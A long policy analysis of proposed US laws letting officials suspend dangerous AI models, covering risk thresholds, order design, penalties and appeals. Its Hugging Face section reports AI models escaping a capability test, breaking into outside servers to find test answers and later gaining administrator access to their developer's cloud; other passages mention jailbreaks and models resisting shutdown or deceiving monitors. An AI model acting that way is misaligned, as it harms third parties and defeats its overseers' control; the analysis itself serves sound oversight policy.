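For weapons, the Act counts only assistance "that is not publicly available". If a free chatbot gives everyone the same attack code, the water-plant company could argue that the code is already public. But the Act separately excludes information that people can find in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model" (roughly, any general-purpose AI model). This exclusion covers a textbook or a website but not a rival's chatbot. If assistance from rival models counted as "publicly available", the words "other than a foundation model" would have almost no effect on weapons cases. That favours the Secretary,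 although the company could respond that the first passage concerns "assistance" and the second "information".

An official deciding whether a model is dangerous has good reason to ignore rival models. Otherwise each of five developers could cite the other four's models in its defense, and the official could never act against any of them. The least careful company would in effect set the standard for everyone.

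Other models are also worth considering before issuing an order, because attackers can switch to them. The Secretary could issue separate orders to several American developers at once, but an order would do little about a Chinese model that people have already downloaded. A smaller model might also fall below the computing threshold and so be outside the Secretary's power.

Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google have proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models; how many kinds of attack it helps with; how much effort an attacker needs to use it; and how easily people can find it. The first criterion benefits a company whose rivals have similar models, but it is still sensible. Anthropic also noted that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak.

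Congress could define danger without considering whether rival models exist, but require the Secretary to address their existence when choosing the remedy. The Secretary would then have to explain in the finding what suspending one model would achieve while attackers could still use the others.

### The Fable 5 jailbreak under each test

Katie Moussouris, a security researcher quoted by The Record, wrote that researchers for the June report had given Fable 5 open-source code containing publicly known flaws and some they had planted, then asked it to fix the code. People assembled the output by hand into scripts that test whether a repair works. She considered this ordinary defensive work and "not a guardrail bypass".

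Under the FRONTIER Act, that report alone would not justify an order. The Act excludes information about the known flaws if people could find it on ordinary websites, and nobody has published a plausible account of how the rest could cause $1 billion in damage or hurt 50 people. The Secretary would have to rely on the chance that a wider jailbreak would expose the hacking abilities that Fable 5 shares with Mythos 5. Anthropic's candour might hurt it here, because its statement on the night of the shutdown said that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. The Secretary could cite that sentence to show that the risk was foreseeable, and then argue, on the literal reading of "present", that the risk had existed since launch.

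A judge who required evidence of near-term harm would probably reject the argument, because nobody had found a universal jailbreak. The argument might succeed if the judge accepted the literal reading, but it would then also apply to nearly every frontier model with dangerous abilities behind its safeguards.

The Kill Switch Act would have given no basis for the order, because Fable 5 did what its users asked, no one died, and the Amazon researchers' work was a kind of testing, which the Act excludes. Anthropic's draft lists cyberattacks as a cause, but the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a judge that a billion-dollar attack was imminent, and on the public evidence it would have failed. That result suits Anthropic, which circulated its draft four months after the order, but it is also the right result for the flaw Amazon reported.

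### The Hugging Face breach under each test

Metz reports in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* that Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI (2026) later explained that it had been testing the hacking ability of its released model GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, with some of their usual safeguards reduced or switched off. The models got out of the test environment and went to Hugging Face's servers to look for the test answers.

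Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the damage, using OpenAI's later technical report. The models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They obtained login credentials and some internal data, downloaded four private code repositories, and got into a few accounts on other services. Neither Axios nor OpenAI reports any deaths or gives a dollar figure for the losses.

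This looks like the sort of event the Kill Switch Act is for. The known harm is below the Act's minimum of 10 deaths or $100 million, but that minimum doesn't apply to a loss of control. However, a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began in a structured test. OpenAI could therefore argue that the Act excludes everything the models did before the test ended.

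The Secretary could reasonably argue that the models left the test when they left OpenAI's systems, because the Act defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment" and OpenAI didn't control Hugging Face's servers. But the Act doesn't define "other structured testing", and a judge could find that a test remains structured even when it goes badly wrong. The Secretary's reading is the better one, because a company shouldn't escape the law just because a break-in to someone else's computers happened during a test. Still, an official who needs to act that night shouldn't have to depend on a court agreeing later.

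OpenAI could also argue that its models were pursuing the goal it intended. The Act defines loss of control as pursuing a goal that the developer or operator did not intend. OpenAI wanted the models to solve the test, and by its account they were "hyperfocused" on doing so, although they used means that nobody had authorised. The Act's list of examples includes altering safety restrictions without permission, which would help the Secretary, but Congress could simply add unauthorised means to the definition.

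The bill's published text carries a date stamp of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its role. So the drafters probably didn't have this breach in mind when they wrote the testing exclusion, and the sponsors had almost no time to reconsider it.

The exclusion is sensible because good testers try to make a model resist shutdown or deceive its monitors, and a company would run fewer of these tests if each success counted as an incident. But the exclusion should not apply when the effects reach someone outside the test. According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models, too, hacked real systems during pre-release testing. If the exclusion applied to such cases, the Act would not cover several of the most serious incidents so far.

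The FRONTIER Act handles testing better in its separate rules on reporting incidents. A developer would not have to report a model's deception if it happens in "an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior", but loss of control has no testing exception. A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened.

The Act's emergency power has no testing exception either, and it covers internal use. The breach fits the listed causes because it was an unsupervised cyberattack and the models had evaded their developer's control. The Secretary would still need to find a material risk of harm far larger than the breach caused. A model that can break into a well-defended company on its own could plausibly do the same to a hospital network or a bank. The danger was also ongoing, because on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI's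 agents began a separate intrusion that eventually gave them administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud.

That would be a reasonable case for suspending OpenAI's internal hacking tests for a few weeks, but a poor one for withdrawing GPT-5.6 Sol from the public. The Act ties the finding to a particular activity, and the test had removed safeguards that public users still faced. The case would also have weakened quickly, because OpenAI reported on 28 July that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model, which Axios describes as the main driver of the breach. A judge applying Anthropic's draft would probably have refused an order by then, even though the draft's list includes both evading control and cyberattacks.

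An order to pause the tests would have been most useful before the breach. An internal team at OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet without permission a month before a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity on 27 June. The staff on duty decided that the test could continue. If an official had learned of these signs at the time, the Kill Switch Act's testing exclusion would probably have applied, since no outsider had yet been affected. Under the FRONTIER Act, a billion-dollar harm would have seemed speculative. Neither bill clearly allowed the government to order a pause at this stage, when it would have caused little disruption and prevented the incident.

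### When a suspension is worth its cost

All three tests concern the harm a model might do or has done. They leave out the losses the order would cause and how much of the danger it would remove. A simple calculation shows why both matter.

Let p be the probability of a disaster if the model stays online and H the harm the disaster would cause. If a suspension removes a share r of that risk, it prevents an expected harm of p × r × H. When the suspension costs C, it is worth ordering if p × r × H is greater than C, which means

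p > C / (rH)

The figures in this example are hypothetical. Suppose that suspending the water-plant model would cost $100 million in lost sales and disrupted work, that a successful attack would do $1 billion of harm, and that the suspension would halve the risk. Then C / (rH) is $100 million divided by $500 million, or 20%, so the suspension is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 20%.

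Now suppose attackers can easily switch to other models, so the suspension removes only a tenth of the risk. The required probability rises to 100%, which means the order would break even only if the attack were certain. If the suspension again removes half the risk but the attack would do $20 billion of harm, the required probability falls to 1%. An official can therefore be right to suspend a model to prevent a very large harm, even if that harm is unlikely.

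H should also include deaths. US regulators commonly value preventing one death at somewhat more than $10 million, so 50 deaths would add over $500 million. The two bills' figures are roughly consistent with this. The FRONTIER Act treats 50 deaths or serious injuries like $1 billion in damage, which is $20 million per person, and the Kill Switch Act treats 10 deaths like $100 million, which is $10 million per death.

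Rival models reduce the cost of a suspension as well as its benefit, because honest users can switch too. If they cut C to $20 million while cutting r to a tenth, the required probability goes back to 20%. But honest users probably find switching harder, since a company may need weeks to rebuild its software around another model, while an attacker only needs one model to work once. Restrictions on hacking help can also harm the people under attack. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face's defenders had to switch in the middle of the breach from an AI lab's model, whose safeguards got in the way, to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

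The same calculation applies to Fable 5. If other models could do what Amazon reported, r was close to zero for that flaw. Both r and H would have been far higher for a universal jailbreak, so the case for the order depended on how likely one was during the shutdown. Anthropic counted hundreds of millions of users, so the shutdown probably cost far more than $100 million, and the chance needed to justify the order rises in proportion to that cost.

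An official will rarely know p to within a factor of ten. The arithmetic is still useful for identifying orders that no plausible probability would justify, such as keeping a model offline after a fix has removed the reported danger. It also shows that narrower orders can be justified at lower probabilities. If blocking requests about industrial control software cost $5 million and removed 40% of the risk of a $1 billion loss, it would be worthwhile at any probability above 1.25%.

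### High or low, fixed or open

People who worry most about officials misusing this power want a high threshold. Anthropic argued in June that shutting down every model with a narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases across the industry, because no developer can yet prevent all such jailbreaks. If every model meets the test, an official will always have a legal excuse to punish a developer they hold a grudge against. Requiring a credible path to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage removes many of those excuses.

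A high threshold also delays action. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the independent verification model behind the FRONTIER Act, praised the bill but asked for tools to make companies fix gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". For example, an IVO might report that a company's safeguards against attacks on water plants are inadequate. If the company ignored the report, the Secretary couldn't issue an emergency order until the danger was catastrophic and imminent. By then the government might have to suspend a model whose safeguards the company could have fixed in a week.

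One threshold can't suit both a small restriction and a full shutdown. The FRONTIER Act requires the same catastrophic danger for restricting a single use as for taking the whole model offline. Congress could allow a short, narrow order on credible evidence of serious harm and keep the current threshold for suspending the whole model. Under that rule, an official who learned of OpenAI's warning signs in June could have paused one set of internal tests without having to predict a billion-dollar disaster.

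Some drafters might prefer an open standard such as "serious risk" to fixed numbers, and European law uses a similarly broad term, "systemic risk". An open standard can cover dangers that nobody thought to list, including the hospital model that gives fatal doses. Fixed numbers can also seem falsely precise, since officials cannot tell in advance whether an attack would injure 45 people or 55.

But the number is useful even if an official doesn't make that prediction. To justify a figure of 50 deaths, the Secretary must describe who would use the model, what they would attack, and why the usual defences would fail. A finding of "serious risk" could leave all that out, as Lutnick's letter largely did, and a judge who defers to the Secretary on the facts would have little to check. Congress should therefore keep the numbers for a full suspension but expand the list of causes to include any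 other conduct by a frontier model that could do equally large harm. The hospital model would then be covered if it threatened more than 50 patients, and the Secretary would still have to show how it threatened them.

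## Writing an order that can be carried out

An official can justify a narrow order on weaker evidence than a full shutdown because it disrupts less, but only if the developer can obey it. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complains that lawmakers want AI kill switches without making clear what a switch would shut off. A developer that can't tell what an order covers, and faces heavy fines for getting it wrong, will probably shut down too much.

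### From one account to the whole model

In *Deployment Corrections* (2023), Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, worked out most of the options for a developer that finds a released model is dangerous. They borrowed from the way cybersecurity teams handle break-ins. They urged developers to keep control over access to their models, train response teams, and warn customers in their contracts that access might change suddenly.

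The table runs roughly from the mildest measure to the strictest.

| Measure | Danger it fits | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Block one account | A single customer or AI agent is doing the harm | The attacker opens another account |
| Disable a capability | One kind of request is dangerous, such as requests for attacks on industrial controls | Attackers disguise the request, and honest engineers lose help |
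| Slow access | The attack needs a very large number of answers | The attacker waits or uses many accounts |
| Limit access to approved groups | Defenders need an ability that criminals would misuse | Somebody steals an approved user's login |
| Return to an earlier version | A recent update caused the problem | The earlier version has the same flaw |
| Suspend the model | Nobody can separate the dangerous uses from the harmless ones | Attackers switch to another model |
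| Stop internal use or training | The model itself acts dangerously, even inside the company | Engineers can't test a repair |

Slowing access does little against a jailbreak. If a jailbreak works once in 100 attempts and the company allows each account 20 requests a day, an attacker with one account has about an 18% chance of success on the first day (1 − 0.99^20) and about 76% within a week (1 − 0.99^140). With ten accounts, the chance on the first day is about 87%. The same limit would make the model useless to most programmers. Slowing access works better against a company copying the model through millions of questions.

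Developers usually keep older models running, so returning to an earlier version is less disruptive than it sounds. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* points out that in June customers lost Anthropic's two most capable models but not the whole service. But by Anthropic's account, even its small Haiku 4.5 could write the exploit demonstration in the Amazon report, so sending users back to older models would not have removed that danger.

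Stopping internal use makes sense after an incident like the Hugging Face breach, where the models did the damage themselves during a company test. Stopping training makes sense if a model breaks into other systems while it is still learning, or if further training is strengthening a dangerous ability. California may go further, as *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces recommendations that include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input.

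Either measure can also hinder a repair. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order that suspended only deployment would still let the company's engineers and outside evaluators test a fix, because the bill doesn't count access for evaluation as deployment. If the Secretary also suspended development and internal use, the order should exempt work on safeguards.

Developers have built many of these controls since 2023, including the classifiers on Fable 5 and the restricted access to Mythos 5. Outsiders still have little evidence of how well such controls would work in an emergency.

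### What a FRONTIER Act order must contain

In the water-plant case, the order would name the company and the model. It would describe "with reasonable particularity" what creates the danger, which is public access to a model whose safeguards the jailbreak defeats. It would then give the Secretary's reasons and the restrictions, which might require the company to refuse requests about industrial control software from anyone except vetted researchers.

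The order must include a timeline for compliance, but the U.S. House of Representatives text sets no minimum. The Secretary could allow 90 minutes, as Lutnick reportedly did in June. A better order would have stages, such as two hours to block the known jailbreak and a day to block the wider category of requests. The order must describe any corrective action the company could take to remove the danger, but the Secretary can still issue an order when nobody knows of a fix.

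The order must also state the criteria for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the company meets them. One criterion might be that a government team tries the jailbreak 3,000 times without success. If the attempts are independent, the team could then be about 95% confident that the jailbreak works less than once in 1,000 attempts (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05). A criterion such as "adequate safeguards" would let the Secretary keep raising the standard.

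Clear criteria also make it harder to bargain over unrelated demands, as Lutnick did in June. The FRONTIER Act doesn't expressly limit the criteria to the danger, so a Secretary could write a demand for computing power into an order. But the Secretary must lift an order once the model would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. A company that had fixed the flaw could therefore refuse the other demands and still have a right to have the order lifted.

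The FRONTIER Act does not require the Secretary to choose the mildest measure that would work. The California recommendations include that rule, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. They would also have the state's Office of Emergency Services investigate after every shutdown order and update its safety guidance. The recommendations need legislation to take effect, and lawmakers can start introducing bills on 7 December. Congress could add the same rule to the FRONTIER Act in one sentence, and a judge could then ask why the Secretary had withdrawn a model instead of blocking one kind of request.

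### Which companies and models an order covers

An order that covered only one company and one named model would be easy to evade. The company could transfer the model to a subsidiary, or change it slightly and release it under a new name. A FRONTIER Act order would bind the developer's affiliates and anyone who takes over their business. It would also bind anyone else who knows about the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them in the activity it restricts. Courts use similar wording to stop people from helping a defendant evade an injunction.

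The order would also cover any version that someone bound by it makes by altering the model's weights, unless the Secretary provides otherwise. The bill's examples include fine-tuning, merging the model with another, and quantization, which stores the weights less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. This keeps people bound by the order from evading it by modifying the model, but it also restricts repaired models. If the water-plant company retrains its model to resist the jailbreak, the restriction still applies to the new version. The Secretary could avoid this by restricting only versions that lack a specified safeguard.

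Under the bill, an order would also cover any model that the company develops after receiving it and trains "in substantial part" on the restricted model's outputs, weights or internal workings. Developers often use one model's answers to train the next, so an order about a single jailbreak could hold up a company's whole next generation of models, even if they didn't have the flaw. The Secretary should limit this part of the order to models that inherit the danger.

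Under the same provision, the order wouldn't bind a rival that had secretly trained its own model on the water-plant model's answers, unless the two companies were working together. The Secretary would need a separate order for that rival.

### Keeping a working off switch

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary order a shutdown, but it doesn't expressly require developers to build the means of carrying one out. The AI Kill Switch Act would do so through a rule that Homeland Security would have to write within 90 days of the Act's passage. The rule would require companies to keep the ability to suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, cut off all users, or shut a model down. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder options, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability or moving users to a backup. The House text calls this a "graduated deployment-corrections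 framework", a phrase that probably comes from the 2023 paper. But the Secretary could still leave those options out of the rule.

The timetable is also odd, because CISA would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting down a model, while the department would have only 90 days to write the binding rule. Companies might have to build their shutdown switches before CISA published its standards.

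After receiving an order, a company would have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the automatic records of how the model ran. Investigators could use them to rerun the model and find out what went wrong. But a preserved model could be stolen, and the bill doesn't require the company to secure it. OpenAI encrypted its research model after the Hugging Face breach, and an order could require encryption too.

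The company would also have to notify users where practicable and confirm to the Secretary that it had carried out the order. Homeland Security would then have to verify this through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. Officials can check in minutes whether a public chatbot has stopped answering, but it would be much harder to confirm that no copy is running on the company's servers.

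It would be better to test a kill switch before anyone needs it. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, California's panel recommended that developers of large AI systems show they can shut their models down. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that independent specialists would regularly test the procedures and check that a model couldn't resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.

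### The argument over whole-model switches

In its October letter to Governor Newsom, Anthropic agreed that every leading developer should be able to shut down its models quickly, but warned that a law focused only on shutdowns could give false comfort, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky*. Infobae's *Anthropic pidió a California que los tribunales puedan suspender modelos de IA* (2026) adds that the company compared good controls to a circuit breaker, which responds where the fault occurs, and thought withdrawing a whole model made sense only in extreme cases. This is consistent with the opposition to mandatory whole-model switches that CNA reported, if Anthropic thinks companies should be able to shut down whole models but doesn't want the law to require it.

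Anthropic is right about most cases. If one customer's AI agent is attacking a water plant, cutting off that customer stops the attack without affecting anyone else. But if the attackers are using hundreds of stolen accounts, or the model is hiding its actions from the company's monitors, the company may not know which customer to cut off. There still needs to be a way to shut off the model for everyone.

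Brendan Steinhauser, an ally of the bill's sponsors who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems when something goes wrong, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. The largest developers could probably meet a shutdown requirement with little difficulty, since Anthropic showed in June that it could withdraw two models in an evening.

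The government also has no good way to step in if a company can't stop its own model. President Trump has said that we "always have something to stop them" (quoted in Scribner, 2026, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*). But Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, found that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI system quickly. They would have to find the computers it was running on and establish who had legal authority to act. Even then, backup generators might keep the system running, as on-site power did in two recent events when data centres lost their grid connections. If the company wouldn't act voluntarily, the realistic route would be through the courts.

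Colgan and colleagues also complain that current proposals concentrate on who should decide and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. The Kill Switch Act's shutdown duty partly addresses this. Congress could meet Anthropic's objection by requiring companies to maintain the narrow controls as well as the main switch, and letting officials order a full shutdown only when the narrow controls wouldn't work.

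### Customers who depend on the model

Suppose a hospital uses the water-plant model to check prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations. If an order meant to prevent deaths in another city stops the model on a Friday evening, the hospital's pharmacists have to check every prescription by hand that night. They may miss a dangerous combination, and patients could die.

Neither bill requires the official to consider this before signing. Under the Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing its general rule on shutdown capability. But an individual order would only have to be proportionate to the incident, and a serious incident could justify a shutdown that does more harm than the incident itself. The FRONTIER Act doesn't mention the people who rely on a model.

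The hospital might also get no warning. The Kill Switch Act requires the company to notify users only after it receives the order. The FRONTIER Act doesn't require notice to users. The Secretary has to publish final orders but not provisional ones, so the hospital could first learn of a provisional order when the model returns an error message.

The June shutdown hurt people who were protecting important systems. Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier that month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. Many foreign governments, including close allies, were already using it to find weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

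The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary exempt particular people or uses, so an order could give hospitals three more days to move to another model. That would work well for the water-plant jailbreak, since hospital staff are unlikely to use it to attack a water plant. An exemption would be a bad idea if the model had started deceiving its operators, because it would leave that model connected to hospitals. In that case the order should move hospitals to an older model immediately. Hospitals should also have a backup ready before any order arrives, since an exemption won't help if the model breaks.

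Any exemption has to use categories the developer can check. A developer usually knows which organisation owns an account and what a user is asking for. It may not know a user's nationality, which is why the June ban on foreign nationals cut off everyone. Officials can avoid ordering a full shutdown by accident if they first ask the developer which groups it can identify.

### Copies on other companies' servers

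A developer may also sell access through several cloud providers, each running the model in its data centres. If the water-plant company blocked the jailbreak on its own website but one provider was slow to update, attackers would move to that provider. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provider that knew about the order and kept helping the company offer the restricted service would probably be acting in concert with it. The Secretary should send the order to every provider at the same time, so none can claim it didn't know. The Kill Switch Act would apply directly to a provider only if the provider met the bill's tests, including $500 million in annual revenue from the technology.

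Some customers run a model where the developer can't reach it. In April Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it had no visibility into its technology in classified settings and no "kill switch" for it, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon would have to turn off such a copy itself. The FRONTIER Act wouldn't force it to, because the Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity.

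Orders are hardest to carry out against open-weight models. An order could make the developer remove its download page, stop offering the model on its own servers and stop publishing new versions, but it couldn't delete the copies that other people already have. It also wouldn't bind somebody who downloaded the water-plant model in March and isn't acting in concert with the developer. The 2023 paper excluded open models from its recommendations because nobody could enforce most of the restrictions.

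The only reliable time to act is before the weights are public. The FRONTIER Act's power covers development, so the Secretary could block a release on the basis of early tests. But the developer only has to publish its risk assessment "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so officials might receive it on the day thousands of people download the model. For models above the bill's computing threshold, Congress could require 30 days' notice before anyone releases the weights. That would delay harmless open models too, but a month's delay seems reasonable because no later order can undo a mistaken release.

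The Kill Switch Act could have a much larger effect on open models than its sponsors have acknowledged. A company that releases a model's weights can't shut down the copies on other people's computers. If Homeland Security applied the shutdown duty to those copies, a covered company could comply only by never releasing the weights. The bill lets the department consider how companies distribute weights when it updates its definitions, but a decision that could amount to a ban on open releases belongs in the statute.

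### Penalties

Each violation of a FRONTIER Act order could cost up to $10 million, with each day counting separately. The Kill Switch Act's maximum is $20 million a day for violating an order and $2 million a day for other breaches, such as failing to maintain a switch. The Kill Switch Act's daily limit is clear, but the FRONTIER Act's is not, because the bill doesn't specify whether a company that serves a banned model to 1,000 customers in a day has committed one violation or 1,000.

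A company with $500 million in annual revenue earns about $1.4 million a day, so either maximum would quickly ruin it. One with $50 billion in annual revenue earns about $137 million a day. It could pay $20 million a day and keep 85% of its revenue, so it might ignore an order during an important product launch.

Criminal liability makes that decision much less attractive, because an executive can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders. Under the FRONTIER Act, anyone who wilfully violates an order, or wilfully directs someone else to, could face up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The threat of prosecution could also make companies overreact to a vague order, although an honest misunderstanding generally isn't wilful. The Kill Switch Act has no criminal penalty of its own.

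The two bills also differ in who imposes the fines. Under the Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security could fine a company directly after offering it a hearing, and would have to consider whether the company had tried in good faith to comply. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Attorney General would have to sue in the federal district court in Washington. Suing could take longer, but the judge would have to issue an injunction once the Attorney General showed that a company had violated an order or was about to. A company that disobeyed the injunction would also be in contempt of court.

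Congress should close a gap in the Kill Switch Act's penalties. A breach caused by a "technical defect" doesn't count as a violation if the company fixes the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This exception is reasonable for a late form or a broken reporting tool, but it also covers emergency orders. If Homeland Security ordered a model offline and the company's switch failed, the company could argue that it had 30 days to repair the switch without paying a fine, while the model kept running.

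## Hearings, appeals and expiry

A company that receives a mistaken order needs a quick way to have it lifted, because customers who rebuild their software around another model may never come back. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company could ask the Commerce Department for a hearing, apply to have the order rescinded and later sue. It could also wait for the order to expire, as every order under the Act does.

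### The first 45 days

The table shows the timeline under the U.S. House of Representatives text if the company and the Secretary of Commerce each take all the time allowed.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect immediately |
| 10 | The company's time to request a hearing runs out |
| 40 | The Secretary must decide, if the company applied on day 10 |
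| 45 | The provisional order lapses, unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses, unless the Secretary renews it |

The warning before day 0 could be very short, perhaps only an hour, because the bill sets no minimum time for the company to respond and fix the problem. If the Secretary thinks the danger is too close for any warning, he or she must explain why in writing, serve the explanation with the order, and promptly offer the company a chance to fix the problem afterwards.

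The company should usually request its hearing at once. The Secretary has 30 days from the request to decide, and the provisional order ends seven days after the decision unless a final order has replaced it. If the water-plant company requests a hearing on day 0, the provisional order must end or be replaced by day 37. If it requests one after day 8, the 45-day limit comes first.

The Secretary also has a reason to decide on time. Once the company has applied, the Secretary can't issue a final order without deciding the case, so the provisional order would lapse on day 45 if the Secretary missed the deadline. The Secretary could then issue another provisional order against the same use of the model only if the facts had materially changed. If the company never applies, the Secretary can issue a final order as soon as the ten days end.

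### A hearing before the official who signed the order

Under the bill, the Secretary would decide whether their own order was justified. A hearing officer could conduct the hearing, but the Secretary would pick the officer, who could come from the team that prepared the order. An official who has just announced that a model could poison a city will find it hard to admit a month later that the evidence was weak. Congress could give the hearing to an administrative law judge borrowed from another agency, since that judge's career wouldn't depend on the Secretary.

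The Secretary bears the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define this phrase, which may not require much. Federal contracting rules use the same words for temporarily suspending a contractor, where they mean enough information to support a reasonable belief that something happened. If the FRONTIER Act means the same, a single credible test in which the water-plant attack worked might be enough, even if the company had tried the jailbreak a thousand times and failed. A drafter who wants the Secretary to show that the danger is more likely real than not should write that into the bill.

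The hearing matters even to a company that expects to lose, because a court will later work mainly from the record the department compiled. The hearing is the company's best chance to add its own test results, usage logs and evidence about the fix to that record. It is also the only stage at which the bill entitles the company to see what the Secretary relied on.

### Answering secret evidence

At the hearing, the company must receive "all information on which the Secretary relied". The bill makes no exception for classified material, although it lets the Secretary redact published orders and send Congress a classified annex.

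If the NSA intercepted messages in which a foreign hacking group discussed using the jailbreak on American water plants, those messages would be the best evidence that an attack was close. The company's engineers could test the jailbreak themselves, but they couldn't respond to messages they had never seen. If the Secretary showed them the messages, the group might learn that it was being monitored. Under a literal reading of the bill, the Secretary would have to either disclose the messages or leave them out of the case, and leaving them out might mean losing a justified order.

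Courts don't usually require that choice. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington considered President Obama's order that a Chinese-owned company sell wind farms near restricted Navy airspace in Oregon. It ruled that the company had a right to see and rebut the unclassified evidence but not the classified evidence. Judges in such cases can read the secret material privately, but they then hear only the government's account of it.

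A better rule for AI orders would require the government to give the developer an unclassified summary specific enough to answer. "Intelligence indicates a risk" would be too vague. If the developer learned from the summary that a foreign group obtained the jailbreak in early May and plans to use it on water utilities, it could search its logs for matching requests and perhaps block the accounts. Lawyers and engineers with security clearances could see the classified details. A developer that works with the Pentagon probably already has such people, but a smaller one might need the government to clear somebody quickly.

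The standard for issuing an order should not be secret. The Atlantic Council argues that the criteria exposing a company to restriction should be public, even though some details of the government's tests may have to stay classified. A company can respond to secret facts if it is given a good summary of them, but it can't show that it met a standard it hasn't seen.

### Orders that no court may ever review

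Under the FRONTIER Act, courts cannot review or pause a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one. A court can then examine both. If the provisional order lapses without a final one, no court can decide under the Act whether the Secretary had a good reason for issuing it.

A Secretary could exploit this by taking a company's model offline for up to 45 days and letting the order lapse without ever defending it before a judge. The ban on repeating an order offers some protection, but a new jailbreak would probably count as a material change in the facts, and researchers often find new jailbreaks. The Secretary could also offer to lift the order early in return for concessions, knowing the company couldn't ask a judge to intervene.

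Congress can usually limit review in this way. The National Law Review notes that the Supreme Court's *Mullins* decision, an immigration case, shows how a statute can displace the ordinary review that companies expect. The FRONTIER Act does preserve claims that the emergency section, or the Secretary's "structure or authority" under the Act, violates the Constitution. But it doesn't clearly preserve a claim that the Secretary used a valid law to punish a company for criticising the President. A judge might hear that claim anyway, because the Supreme Court expects Congress to be explicit when it bars constitutional claims. The drafters could remove the doubt by preserving all constitutional claims.

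The limit is hardest to defend when combined with the Act's criminal penalty. An executive who wilfully disobeyed a provisional order could go to prison even though no court had been able to review the order. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on challenging wartime price controls during a criminal trial, but those defendants could have challenged the controls earlier in a special court, an option that a company under a provisional order doesn't have.

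If a court struck down the ban on review, it would have to decide whether the power to issue provisional orders could survive without it. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the bill has no severability clause, a provision that the rest of a law should stand if one part is struck down. Judges often preserve the rest anyway, but Congress shouldn't leave an emergency power to depend on their doing so.

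A company might have to wait six weeks to reach a judge after a properly issued provisional order, but it could sue immediately if the Secretary bypassed the Act and used export controls instead.

### The lawsuit over a final order

Only the federal district court in Washington could hear a challenge to a final order. It would have to set a schedule within ten days of the lawsuit's filing and move as fast as possible, but the bill gives no deadline for a ruling. Either side could appeal within 30 days of the judgment, and the appeals court would also have to act quickly.

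Under the "arbitrary and capricious" test, the company would have to show that the Secretary's decision was unreasonable or unlawful. The burden therefore shifts to the company when it first appears before a neutral decision-maker.

The order would remain in force during the case unless the judge granted a stay, which would pause it. Judges normally consider four things before granting one: how likely the challenger is to win, whether it will suffer harm that money can't repair, how a stay would affect others, and the public interest. The FRONTIER Act appears to replace that test by letting the court stay a final order "only if" it determines that the order is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. A judge might therefore have to finish deciding the case before pausing the order, even if the judge thought the company would probably win and could see it losing customers every day.

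That could make the lawsuit useless in practice. If the judge takes four months to rule, a 90-day order will have expired or the Secretary will have renewed it on a new finding. A judge can sometimes rule on an expired order when the same dispute is likely to recur, but the ruling wouldn't restore lost sales, and the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't provide money damages. Congress should restore the ordinary test for a stay.

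A company that wants to challenge a final order has to bring its own lawsuit. If it ignores the order and the Attorney General sues to enforce it, the company can't argue in its defense that the order was invalid.

The bill doesn't restrict these lawsuits to developers, so a customer that lost access to a model because of a final order might be able to sue under the usual rules, as Legion LegalTech did in June. But only the developer can request the hearing or apply for rescission. A hospital that needs three more days to move its prescription checks to another model can't wait for a lawsuit. Congress could let critical users ask the Secretary for a short exemption and require the Secretary to answer within a day.

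### Rescission and renewal

A company that admits the problem and has fixed it would usually get the order lifted most quickly by applying to have it rescinded. It can apply at any time, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days and give written reasons for a refusal. The hearing is better suited to a company that denies there was ever a danger. The bill does not stop a company from using both.

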